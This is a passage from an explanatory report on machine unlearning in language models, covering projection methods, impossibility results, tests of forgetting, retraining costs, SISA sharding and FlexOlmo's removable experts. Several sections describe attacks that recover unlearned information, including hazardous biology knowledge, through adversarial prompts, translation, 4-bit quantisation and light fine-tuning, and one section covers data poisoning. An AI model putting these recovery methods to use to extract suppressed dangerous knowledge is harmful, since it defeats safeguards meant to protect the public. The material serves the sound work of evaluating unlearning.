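One way to limit such interference is to restrict the directions in which later updates can move the weights. A layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. If an update ΔW satisfies

ΔW × x = 0

then the layer responds to x exactly as it did before. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, store the main directions of the inputs that earlier forget sets produced in each layer. They then subtract from every new update the part that acts on those directions. The developer doesn't need to keep the forgotten texts for this.

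The projection was tested on a 1-billion-parameter model with five requests, each to unlearn two TOFU authors. The model's overall usefulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.599 before unlearning. Gradient ascent reduced it to 0.159 without the projection and 0.461 with it, while NPO reduced it to 0.496 without the projection and 0.532 with it. Of the four methods tested, training the model to answer "I don't know" had the lowest score without the projection, 0.037, but scored 0.465 with it.

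The projection has limited capacity because each request leaves fewer directions free for the next. In these experiments, a request could use up to 256 directions per layer. Most of the weight tables in the smaller model take 2,048 inputs, so eight requests at the full allowance would use up all their directions. A lower allowance would make room for more requests but weaken the protection of earlier deletions. Belieni and colleagues tested only five requests, on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and did not try to extract the forgotten facts.

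Even 300 requests is few compared with the many thousands of links that Google took down under the right to be forgotten. A developer could process requests in batches, which reduces the number of rounds but makes each person wait. Xu and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately ruin a model by sending a flood of deletion requests.

### When there is little to remove

Better formulas and more careful sampling may reduce this damage, but some obstacles would remain. As with the circles that a retrained model still recognises, unlearning typical items should change a model very little. Suppose a developer trained a model on a million recipes and another thousand that it used without the cooks' permission. If gradient ascent makes the model noticeably worse at those thousand, it has probably damaged the model's general knowledge of cooking, which the retrained baseline would have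 kept. The cooks therefore can't expect unlearning to take away much of what the developer gained from their recipes.

To act on this, the developer has to know how much of a pattern the model would still have learned without the forget set, and the weights may not contain that information. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove a result of this kind for simple learning programs. Their result concerns "forget-only" unlearning, in which the program gets the trained model and the items to forget, but no retained data or other records.

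Suppose a program learns a club's minimum age by taking the lowest age in its admission records. It would learn 18 from records containing the ages 18, 21 and 40, and also from records containing 18, 35 and 40. If the 18-year-old then asked for their record to be deleted, retraining would give 21 in the first case and 35 in the second. A forget-only program receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it must treat them alike and can't match retraining in both.

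A model can make deletion possible by storing more than it needs for its ordinary task. For programs like this one, Radić and colleagues show that handling any deletion of up to m items can require on the order of m times as much information about the training data as the learned limit contains. This is awkward for privacy, because a model built to delete data on request would have to memorise more of it in the meantime. Alternatively, the retained data or other records can be kept outside the model. The exact method for support vector machines from around 2000 worked because the program still had the other examples.

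These proofs concern a guarantee that has to hold for every dataset and every request, so they don't show that a typical request will fail. Large language models also memorise a good deal without being designed to. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use this memorisation.

### When the order of training matters

A developer who knows exactly what to remove may still not know the order in which the model saw its training data, and that order affects the final weights. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study what happens when two models trained on the same data in different orders go through the same unlearning procedure. They focus on "local" methods, which use only the gradient of the loss on the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO are local if the developer leaves out the retain term.

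Their theorem is about linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. With a single weight and a single forgotten example whose input is x, the gap between the two models after t steps of gradient ascent is

gap after t steps = (1 + 2 × learning rate × x²)^t × gap at the start

The gap between the two models grows because the update is larger the further a model's prediction already is from the forgotten answer. If the gap grows by 10% a step, a gap of 0.01 becomes 1.17 after 50 steps. Two models that far apart can't both be close to the same retrained baseline.

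Giving each model its own baseline, retrained in that model's order, would help only for a while. The two baselines stay a fixed distance apart while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing, so after enough steps at least one unlearned model must fail to match even its own baseline. Developers normally stop long before that, so the early steps matter more in practice than the theorem.

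Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, one after another: general instructions, TOFU's author profiles, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied only the position of the refusals in this sequence, then had every model unlearn the refusals in the same way. The models diverged within a few steps. For some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

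In all but one combination of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, the average log probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 when the model had learned them first and by 2.9 when it had learned them last.

The training order also affected whether forgetting extended to other phrasings. In a smaller experiment, a model learned two phrasings of the same unsafe answer, and the researchers had it unlearn one of them. Both phrasings became unlikely with two of the six training orders, but only the targeted one did with the other four. A developer who has a model unlearn the sentence that accuses Dorian of fraud may therefore leave "Dorian cheated his clients" intact because of the training order, not the unlearning method.

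These experiments compare the models with one another, so they don't measure how far each is from a retrained model. Their results also don't apply to methods that use a retain set, which most developers would add. A retain set gives the program information that the forget set lacks, but Yu and colleagues expect the amount needed to grow with the variety of the data. A developer that knows its own training history could in principle take the order into account, but a company that has downloaded someone else's model usually can't, because it doesn't know that history.

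### From experiments to products

In the experiments in this section, researchers altered models with published weights. The results are evidence of what the methods can do, but they don't show what companies do to the models they sell. The largest model had tens of billions of parameters, and the forget sets were tidier than a list of every page that mentions a real person would be. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning methods will ever deliver full legal compliance, though they expect them to offer limited benefits.

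In September 2026, Shi's team presented its own method for models that handle pictures at a conference in Sweden. The method trains the model to refuse questions about the private data, then blocks the parts of that change that conflict with what the model should keep. People at the conference most often asked when the method would come into use. Shi told 王 that it is not yet perfect, because some private details can still come out and some answers about pictures need to be more accurate. The team plans to move from invented people to public information about real ones. Shi would like platforms that receive a deletion request to tell the user whether they have also dealt with what the model learned, and how anyone could verify it.

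## Testing whether unlearned information is gone

Suppose a company tells Dorian that its model has unlearned the accusation of fraud. If he asks the chatbot about himself and it repeats the story, the company's claim is false. If the story doesn't come up, he has learned much less, because the model may still repeat it if someone words the question differently, asks in Spanish or trains the model a little further. In any test of forgetting, finding the information is usually good evidence that the model kept it, but failing to find it shows only that the methods the tester tried didn't recover it.

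The table lists the main tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the tester needs | What the test can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | The chatbot | Whether someone who asks plainly gets the information |
| Reworded, translated or adversarial questions | The chatbot, and for some attacks the weights | Whether the forgetting extends beyond the wording of the forget set |
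| Comparison with the retrained baseline | A model trained without the data | Whether the answers match those of a model that never had the data |
| Reading the activations | The weights before and after unlearning | Whether the model still processes the forgotten texts differently from other texts |
| Compressing the weights | The weights | Whether the forgetting survives a routine step before release |
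| Further training on other text | The weights and some computing power | Whether the weights still hold the information in a form that is easy to bring back |

### Direct questions

The easiest test is to ask the model the questions in the forget set and score its answers, but the scores can mislead. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example from TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, in which the model is asked what language an author writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the overlap in wording from 1.00 to 0.20. Both changes suggest success, but the model's answer still contained the key fact, "English".

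A model that outputs gibberish also passes this test, so testers need to check that the model has kept its other knowledge, which broad exams measure poorly. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) asked unlearned models harmless questions that the original model could answer. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of them.

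Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, found similar damage with an extended version of the WMDP benchmark, which covers knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. For each field they added 100 harmless questions on closely related subjects. Unlearning biology with RMU, the method that pushes activations towards a random point, lowered the Zephyr-7B model's score on the general exam MMLU by only about one point, but its score on the harmless biology questions fell from 98% to 47%. A language model wrote these questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity ones. The original models got nearly all of them right, so the questions are probably easier than the expert level Diamant and colleagues intended, which makes the drop more serious.

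### Reworded and adversarial questions

Gupta and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested whether adversarial prompts can extract unlearned information from models that don't reveal it when asked plainly. They took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned about TOFU's 200 authors and had it unlearn two of them. For each of 40 questions about those two, a second language model wrote and revised eight kinds of prompts designed to get round the unlearning. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

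| Method | Forget quality on plain questions | Responses to adversarial prompts that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO (NPO plus training on plausible alternative answers) | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Judged by forget quality, SimNPO was almost indistinguishable from the retrained baseline, yet three-quarters of its responses leaked.

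The percentages are less exact than they look. A person who checked ten responses agreed with the judge on seven. Twice the judge had counted a fluent but wrong answer as a leak. In one of those answers, the model listed an author's parents as an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer. A model never trained on the authors would presumably also give some answers like this, and the study doesn't report how often. If the judge counted 30% of such a model's answers as leaks, NPO's 72.8% would mean that about three-quarters of the gap in leak rate between the original model and the never-trained one remained after unlearning. If it counted 60%, less than half of the gap would have remained.

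A leaked fact is also better evidence that information remains in a model if the model is unlikely to have guessed it. Two of the published examples concern an author named Al-Kuwaiti. A model could guess from his name that he was born in Kuwait City, but it could hardly guess that he won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize.

Diamant and colleagues ran a similar comparison on dangerous knowledge, with five methods and two models. On Llama-3-8B, RMU and SimNPO seemed equally effective when the biology questions were asked plainly, with 25.0% and 26.1% right, where guessing gives 25%. Under the most effective attack, the RMU model got 28.1% right and the SimNPO model 60.1%, compared with 69.1% before unlearning. But the RMU model also got only 26% of the harmless biology questions right, so it had apparently lost the whole subject along with the dangerous part.

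Most of this recovery required access to the weights. After unlearning with OrthoGrad, the Llama model got 62.5% of the dangerous biology questions right when the attack used the weights to search for an effective prompt. When the attackers could only talk to the model, it did no better than guessing. But conversation alone raised one Zephyr model's score from 26.6% to 54.1%, so a developer can't count on keeping the weights secret to make up for weak unlearning.

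### Questions in other languages

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used versions of TOFU in five languages, with Hindi and Chinese also in Latin letters. They had models unlearn facts about 20 authors in one language, then tested the models in the others. Their method, UNLEARN, estimates which part of the weights carries the chosen facts and subtracts it. The table gives forget quality for Llama 3, with 0.1 as the pass mark.

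| Language of the test | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | below 0.001 |
| Italian | 0.249 | below 0.001 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.090 |
| Hindi in its own script | 0.040 | 0.154 |

A company that made its model unlearn Dorian's story in English and tested it in three European languages would have missed the failure in Hindi. Lizzo and Heck suggest this pattern arises because a model stores a fact partly in a form shared by all languages and partly in forms specific to each. When they removed the shared part, the model forgot in every language, while removing a language-specific part mainly affected that language.

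Gupta and colleagues found little leakage with translated questions. German was worst at 10%, and nothing leaked in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. But they don't report how the model did in those languages before unlearning, so it may never have been able to answer in them. In Lizzo and Heck's experiments, the original model clearly failed the forgetting test in every language, so it had something to forget in each. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that unlearning doesn't reliably carry over between languages, and warns that it can even reinforce harmful content in another language.

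### Comparison with a retrained model

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls comparison with a retrained model the gold standard but describes retraining as infeasible for modern language models. Most studies therefore use substitutes, and their results are hard to compare because the substitutes differ from study to study.

The baseline shows the score to expect from a model that never had the data, which is often above zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, gave models the beginnings of BBC news articles and measured how closely the continuations resembled the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 58.4 and the baseline model, retrained without the articles, scored 20.8, presumably because much news prose is predictable. A model that had unlearned the articles with NPO and a retain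 term scored 0.3, so far below the baseline that the articles must still have been affecting its output.

### Reading the activations

A tester who has the model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as well as its answers. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether a text belonged to the forget set. If unlearning had made the model like the retrained one, the activations should contain little information that the classifier could use.

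They measured the remaining information in bits. A single yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so scores range from 0, when nothing about the label survived, to 1, when all of it did. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU, 0.41 bits remained after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO, 0.14 after SimNPO and 0.08 after RMU. The retrained model scored 0.002, which shows that the classifier wasn't simply picking up a difference in style between the two groups of texts.

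The classifier can detect that a text was in the forget set, but it can't recover the facts in it. It could show that a model retains traces of the posts about Dorian, but not that anyone could recover the accusation. For a patient, though, the trace itself may be sensitive, for instance if every record in the dataset came from an HIV clinic. The number of remaining bits also correlated with how easily two known attacks could reverse the unlearning (0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a membership inference test).

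The method gives a lower bound, so it can show that information remains but not that it is gone. RMU left the fewest bits here, for example, but it leaked the most in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues. The models and settings differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but a developer that reports only its best test could make almost any method look good. Goel and colleagues want auditors to have access to the weights because a model can pass tests of its answers and still contain traces of the unlearned information. They compare this access to inspecting source code instead of only trying to break in from outside.

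### Compressing the weights

Quantisation stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a forum post, points out that this step is routine. A developer may therefore test one version of a model and release another.

Zhang and colleagues describe a simple scheme that rounds every weight to a grid. If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the grid consists of multiples of 0.1 at 4 bits and multiples of 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. At 4 bits both values round to 0.3, which erases the change. At 8 bits they round to about 0.319 and 0.331, so the change survives. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to protect the model's other abilities, so coarse rounding can undo much of the unlearning.

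For methods with a retain term, Zhang and colleagues found that models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average before compression and 83% after 4-bit compression. These are the scores on the news articles:

| Model | Uncompressed | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 |
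| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | – | 18.5 |

After 4-bit compression, the model treated with NPO reproduced the articles about as well as the compressed original model. The retrained model didn't improve when compressed, so compression can't have supplied the text.

Work since that 2024 result suggests that much of the problem is avoidable. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) traces it to how the training software stored the weights. The software used a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A typical unlearning step of 0.00001 is less than half that gap, so the software rounded the weight back to its old value every time. Only weights very close to zero could move, and 4-bit formats tend to round those to zero. In two widely used packages, between 83% and 95% of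 the weights had exactly the same value after unlearning as before.

Yuan and Yuan changed only the rounding. Their version rounds up or down at random, with odds that depend on how close each of the two options is, so small steps add up on average. In three runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, the amount of text that came back after 4-bit compression fell from 24.9 points to 2.1. Some very coarse compression still caused leaks. They also warn that the model can forget too much, so developers may have to lower the learning rate.

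One of the two packages, OpenUnlearning, rounds numbers badly when it runs on a single graphics processor, but not in its usual set-up for several. Gupta and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both used OpenUnlearning, so depending on their hardware, some of the leaks they found could be due to the software and not the unlearning methods.

Newer methods also hold up better under compression. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept its scores low after 4-bit compression. In the same tests, RMU's scores fell, while SimNPO's rose by about 30 points on news and 71 on books. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits for its own method, though 4-bit compression made the model somewhat less useful. Developers now have little excuse for skipping this test, since it takes few resources to run and some methods pass it.

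### Further training on other text

Anyone with the weights can train a model further, and companies often do so to adapt models to their own work. If a little training on text without the unlearned information brings it back, the weights probably held it all along. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which RMU lowered a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on just five texts from the retain set raised the score to 62.4%.

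Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test unlearning by giving an attacker some of the facts that a model should have lost and measuring whether training on those facts brings back others. To check that the test can find deliberately hidden information, they taught a model invented birthdays in one set of layers and had it unlearn them by changing other layers. The test still recovered birthdays, according to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a forum post about the work. The post adds that the test may fail to recover information that is still there if a developer has made the model resistant to fine-tuning.

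Text that shares only its sentence form with unlearned information can restore more of it than text about the same subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, had a 7-billion-parameter model unlearn ten TOFU authors and then tried to recover their full names. They trained it either on other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born, or on questions and answers about the names of different authors, which were phrased like the forgotten facts but otherwise unrelated to them. The similarly phrased text brought back far more names. At one stage of gradient ascent, a small amount of training on it restored names that no amount of training on the same authors' other facts had restored.

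Their explanation is that unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" and had affected the names less. Once training on similar sentences restores the phrase, the model produces the name too. In a separate test on Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless filler text brought back about as much information as descriptions of the characters did.

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model can screen out training data that mention Dorian, but they can hardly reject every customer whose sentences resemble the ones that accused him. A partial remedy is to reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning. When Yoon and colleagues did this, the names stopped coming back after 50 steps of unlearning, and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

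### When the test supplies the answer

Feng and colleagues raise the best objection to the stronger tests, which is that a test can teach a model the information it is meant to detect. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. The model then did significantly better on questions about the other authors, even though it had never been trained on any text about them. The questions evidently contained patterns that made the right options easier to pick. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, a tester might have mistaken the improvement for retained knowledge.

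Prompts can also contain the answers. Some attacks search for a string of 100 tokens that makes a model answer correctly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold about 100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits. Getting 55% of 1,300 four-option questions right takes roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could contain all the answers needed for that score. To test whether this happens in practice, Feng and colleagues optimised a string on a model that had memorised the test questions and gave it to the original model, which hadn't. The original model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

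Diamant and colleagues used an attack of this type, so part of their 60.1% may come from the prompt, although they discarded another attack because its prompts gave away clues. Full names are much safer evidence, because training on other people's names can't teach a model "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". Yoon and colleagues counted a success only when the model produced an author's exact name.

Developers can generally correct for this by also running every attack on a model that was never trained on the data, and counting only the difference in results. A developer that can't afford to retrain a model without the data could use an older one, trained before the posts about Dorian appeared. If the same attack makes the older model accuse him too, the accusation came from the test.

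### Poisoned data

A training item can influence a model without teaching it a fact that anyone could ask about. Researchers have studied this with poisoned data, which attackers plant to make a model misbehave. Poisoned data is convenient for testing because researchers know its effect and can measure whether that effect is gone.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested unlearning on poisoned image classifiers and language models. Some of the poison lowered overall accuracy, some changed the result for chosen inputs, and some consisted of random noise. Existing unlearning methods failed to remove the effects across these attacks, even with a fairly large computing budget. They saw signs of promise but concluded that the methods offered little advantage over retraining.

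Later results are more mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that success in image classifiers depends heavily on the type and scale of the attack. One method preserved accuracy when it unlearned 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when it unlearned 5,000. Developers may also find only part of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that retraining then fails too, because the new model learns the same behaviour from the poison that remains. Their method works from the part the developer has found, and it lost 1.41% of accuracy on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier technique. In this situation, the right test is whether the bad behaviour has stopped, rather than whether the model matches a retrained one.

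### Do these tests overstate the risk?

A developer could reply that the results come from small models, invented facts and attackers far more determined than ordinary users. Most of the models did have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Gupta and colleagues say that larger ones may behave differently. Unlearned information could be either easier or harder to recover from larger models.

Testing with invented facts may make unlearning look better than it is. Deeb and Roger's work suggests that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may overestimate robustness compared with tests on facts from pre-training, which is the stage most complaints about web data concern.

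How much determined attackers matter depends on who wants the information and who has the model's weights. Dorian mainly worries about an employer typing his name into a chatbot. If the company hosts the model and keeps the weights private, plain and reworded questions cover most of what employers will do, so the reply is a good one in his case. It fails for someone hiding from a violent partner, because one persistent person is enough to put them in danger. It also fails for knowledge of biological weapons, because the purpose of unlearning that knowledge is to keep it from determined attackers.

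When a model's weights are published, unlearned information can cause harm even without an attacker. A company may unintentionally restore the information by compressing the model or fine-tuning it on its own customers' questions. An author may also want to know whether a model still benefits from a pirated book, which is a separate question from the risk of attack.

### A checklist for claims of forgetting

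Lizzo and Heck recommend that every claim of forgetting state which ways of getting at the information someone has tested. These questions go a little further:

1. Does the developer claim that the data no longer influence the weights, or only that the product no longer gives the answer? Tests of the answers can support only the second claim.
2. Did the testers use the version that people will actually run, after compression? For a claim about the weights, did they also switch off the output filters?
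3. Did they use wordings that were not in the forget set, and every language and script that the product supports? Could the model answer in those languages before unlearning?
4. How did a model that never had the data score on the same tests? If there is no such model, were the facts too specific to guess?
5. If outsiders will have the weights, did the information stay away after further training on ordinary text, including text with similar sentences?
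6. What happened to harmless knowledge close to the forgotten subject? A high score on a general exam doesn't answer this.
7. How many questions did the testers ask, and did people check a sample of the automatic scores?
8. Who chose the tests, and did the developer publish the ones that the model failed?
9. Has anyone repeated the tests since the last update or the last unlearning request?

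## Retraining without the data, and models built for deletion

A developer can avoid most of these tests by training a new model without the data. The new model never trained on the posts about Dorian, so nobody has to try translated or adversarial prompts to find out whether those posts still influence its weights. Retraining guarantees this only for the items on the developer's list, though, and it can be very expensive. Some cheaper methods give the same guarantee, but the developer usually has to plan for them before training starts.

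### The price of a full run

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI spent about $490 million on training Grok 4, a language model released in July 2025. The estimate multiplies 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on the falling value of purchased chips and electricity prices, gave the same total. Both rely on the same count of hours, which comes largely from xAI's often vague public statements, so the true cost could be quite different.

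Small models are far cheaper to train. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on 512 of the same chips in three days. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $74,000, so a developer could hardly cite cost as a reason not to retrain such a model.

The cost of retraining at the frontier depends on whether the developer wants the old model back or a competitive one. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If rental prices fall at the same rate, repeating Grok 4's training run a year later would cost about $330 million. Training a model that is competitive by then would cost about $1.7 billion, if Grok 4 was typical of its time. Retraining an old model therefore gets cheaper every year, but also less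 worthwhile, because the resulting model is outdated.

Retraining a model also costs much less than the original project did. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% of the budgets at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A developer that retrains already knows which settings work, so it doesn't have to repeat the experiments. But it also keeps whatever it learned from experiments on the problematic data.

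Bogen and colleagues suggest that developers retrain once for a whole batch of deletion requests, but the cost still adds up if requests keep coming. California gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, which they can extend to 90. A company that retrained a model of Grok 4's size every 90 days would spend about $2 billion a year.

### SISA: retraining one shard

*Machine Unlearning*, by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, a way to retrain only part of a system. The developer divides the data into non-overlapping shards and trains a separate model on each. To answer a question, the system runs all the models and, in the simplest version, takes a majority vote.

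Suppose there are 20 shards and Susan's page is in the seventh. The other 19 models were not trained on the page, so the developer deletes the page from its shard and retrains only the seventh model, which is 5% of the work. This removes the page's influence as completely as full retraining would.

The saving shrinks quickly when many people ask at once. A random deletion misses any given shard with a probability of 19/20, so k deletions affect on average

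shards affected = 20 × (1 − (19/20)^k)

| Random deletions in one batch | Shards affected, out of 20 | Share of the system to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saved time only while there were fewer than about three requests per shard, which would be about 60 requests for the 20 shards here. Handling 50 requests one by one would be even slower than handling them together, because each request means retraining one shard, and 50 of those retrainings add up to two and a half full runs.

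Deleting a text that appears several times can affect as many models as several separate requests. If Susan's number is on nine pages in random shards, removing it affects seven of the 20 models on average. A developer that can predict the requests can reduce the number of models affected by putting items that are likely to be deleted together in the same shard, such as all the books from one publisher. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this idea for a company whose users in some countries ask for deletion more often than users in others.

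Each model in a SISA system learns from only a fraction of the data, which reduces accuracy on harder tasks. With 20 shards, the system handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number pictures 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the system handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among its top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points. Starting each model from one already trained on other data reduced the loss to about two points, but deleting any of that other data requires retraining the starting model as well.

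This design would suit a large language model badly. Such a model gets its general ability from training on an enormous range of text, and each of the 20 separate models would train on only a twentieth of it. If each were as large as the original, every answer would also take 20 times the computation. Bogen and colleagues add that a developer can't apply SISA to a model that already exists, such as Meta's Llama 3, because the data has to be divided into shards before training.

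### Going back to a checkpoint

The slices in SISA are useful even without the shards. The developer trains on the data in portions and saves the weights before each new one. If someone later asks for a deletion, the developer returns to the last version saved before training reached the item and repeats the training from there without it. Developers of large models already save such versions, called checkpoints, so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails.

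How much this saves depends on when the item first appeared. Suppose that n copies are scattered at random through the run. They cut it into n + 1 stretches, which have the same length on average, and only the first stretch is free of the data. So

expected share of training saved = 1 / (n + 1)

If the data to be removed appears once in training, restarting from just before that point saves half the run on average. With nine copies, restarting before the first one saves a tenth. For a run that costs $490 million, those savings are $245 million and $49 million. If 999 pages quote a passage, the developer can expect to save only $490,000. Repeated passes over the data also reduce the saving. With two passes, even a single copy appears in the first half of the run, so the average saving falls to a quarter.

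A developer can improve these odds by training on its most doubtful data last. Fine-tuning data already come last, so a developer that finds a problem with them can return to the base model and repeat a small part of the training. But this order tends to make approximate unlearning harder. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, models were slowest to unlearn what they had learned last.

Rollback is exact only if the problematic data had no influence on the checkpoint. To choose the right checkpoint, the developer needs a record of which documents went into each batch. It also has to check for less direct uses of the data. For example, the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, gets its vocabulary from a sample of text before training begins. If that sample included a pirated book, the book slightly influenced every checkpoint.

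### Certified removal

Certified removal gives up the exact match but keeps a mathematical guarantee. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues defined it in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019). Their condition is the relaxed match to the retrained baseline with δ set to zero. For every set S of possible models,

e^−ε ≤ P(model after removal is in S) / P(retrained model is in S) ≤ e^ε

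Suppose someone examining a model thinks it equally likely that the developer retrained it or used the removal method. If ε is 0.1, the weights can raise their confidence in either answer from 50% to at most 52.5%. If ε is 1, the limit is 73%, so the guarantee is much weaker.

The method corrects the weights in a single step, using the same ingredients as an influence function:

new weights = old weights + (curvature)⁻¹ × slope of the loss on the removed item

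The step brings the weights close to those retraining would have produced, but the remaining difference could reveal the deleted item. The developer therefore adds random noise to the loss during the original training, which varies the final weights enough to hide a small difference. The errors from successive deletions add up, and once they exceed what the noise can hide, the developer has to retrain.

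To prove that the remaining error is small, Guo and colleagues assume that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, that training reached this point, and that the curvature changes only gradually. These assumptions suit simple classifiers but not large language models. A language model's loss has many low points, so training on a slightly different dataset may lead to a distant one, and developers normally stop before reaching any of them. The curvature is also too big to calculate exactly, since for 7 billion weights it consists of about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers. A developer could still approximate the step, but the certificate would no longer apply. For deep networks, Guo and colleagues certified removal only from the last layer, on top of a network trained on public data.

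Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, gives a similar bound before anyone asks for a deletion. It limits how much any one item can affect the model, but Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the limit is never zero, since a model that no item could affect would learn nothing. The bound also weakens when several items are deleted together. If ε is 0.1 for a single page, it is 0.9 for nine pages, and the ratio in the formula can be as high as 2.5.

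### Models with removable parts

FlexOlmo applies separate training to a large language model without needing a full model for each dataset. It is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's modules, called experts. One expert learns from public web text. The owner of another dataset, such as a news archive, takes a copy of the public model, freezes everything except one new expert, and trains that expert on the archive for 50 billion tokens. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen public expert, the new experts can be used together even though their owners never share data.

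The developer removes the archive by deleting the news expert and its entry in the router. This takes no training, and the developer can leave out the expert for some users and keep it for others. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

With all eight experts, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 across a wide range of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller comparison with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much. So in these experiments, keeping the data separate lowered scores little or not at all when the amount of computation was the same.

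The guarantee applies only to a whole dataset, so removing one journalist's articles means retraining the news expert, which takes about 5% of the tokens used for the public model. The guarantee doesn't cover the public expert, which every other expert depends on. Susan's web page would probably be in the public expert's training data.

An optional last step weakens the guarantee slightly. After combining the experts, the developer can adjust the router using public texts that resemble each private dataset, chosen by a classifier trained on the private data. If the developer then deletes the news expert, the other experts' router entries still reflect an adjustment that used texts chosen with the news data. For strict removal, the developer would have to repeat the step without the news data or skip it, which lowers the average from 52.4 to 51.3.

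While an expert is part of the model, its training data can leak. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and sampled ten continuations per document. The complete FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 1.6% for a model trained only on the mathematical data and 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on them. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their expert with differential privacy.

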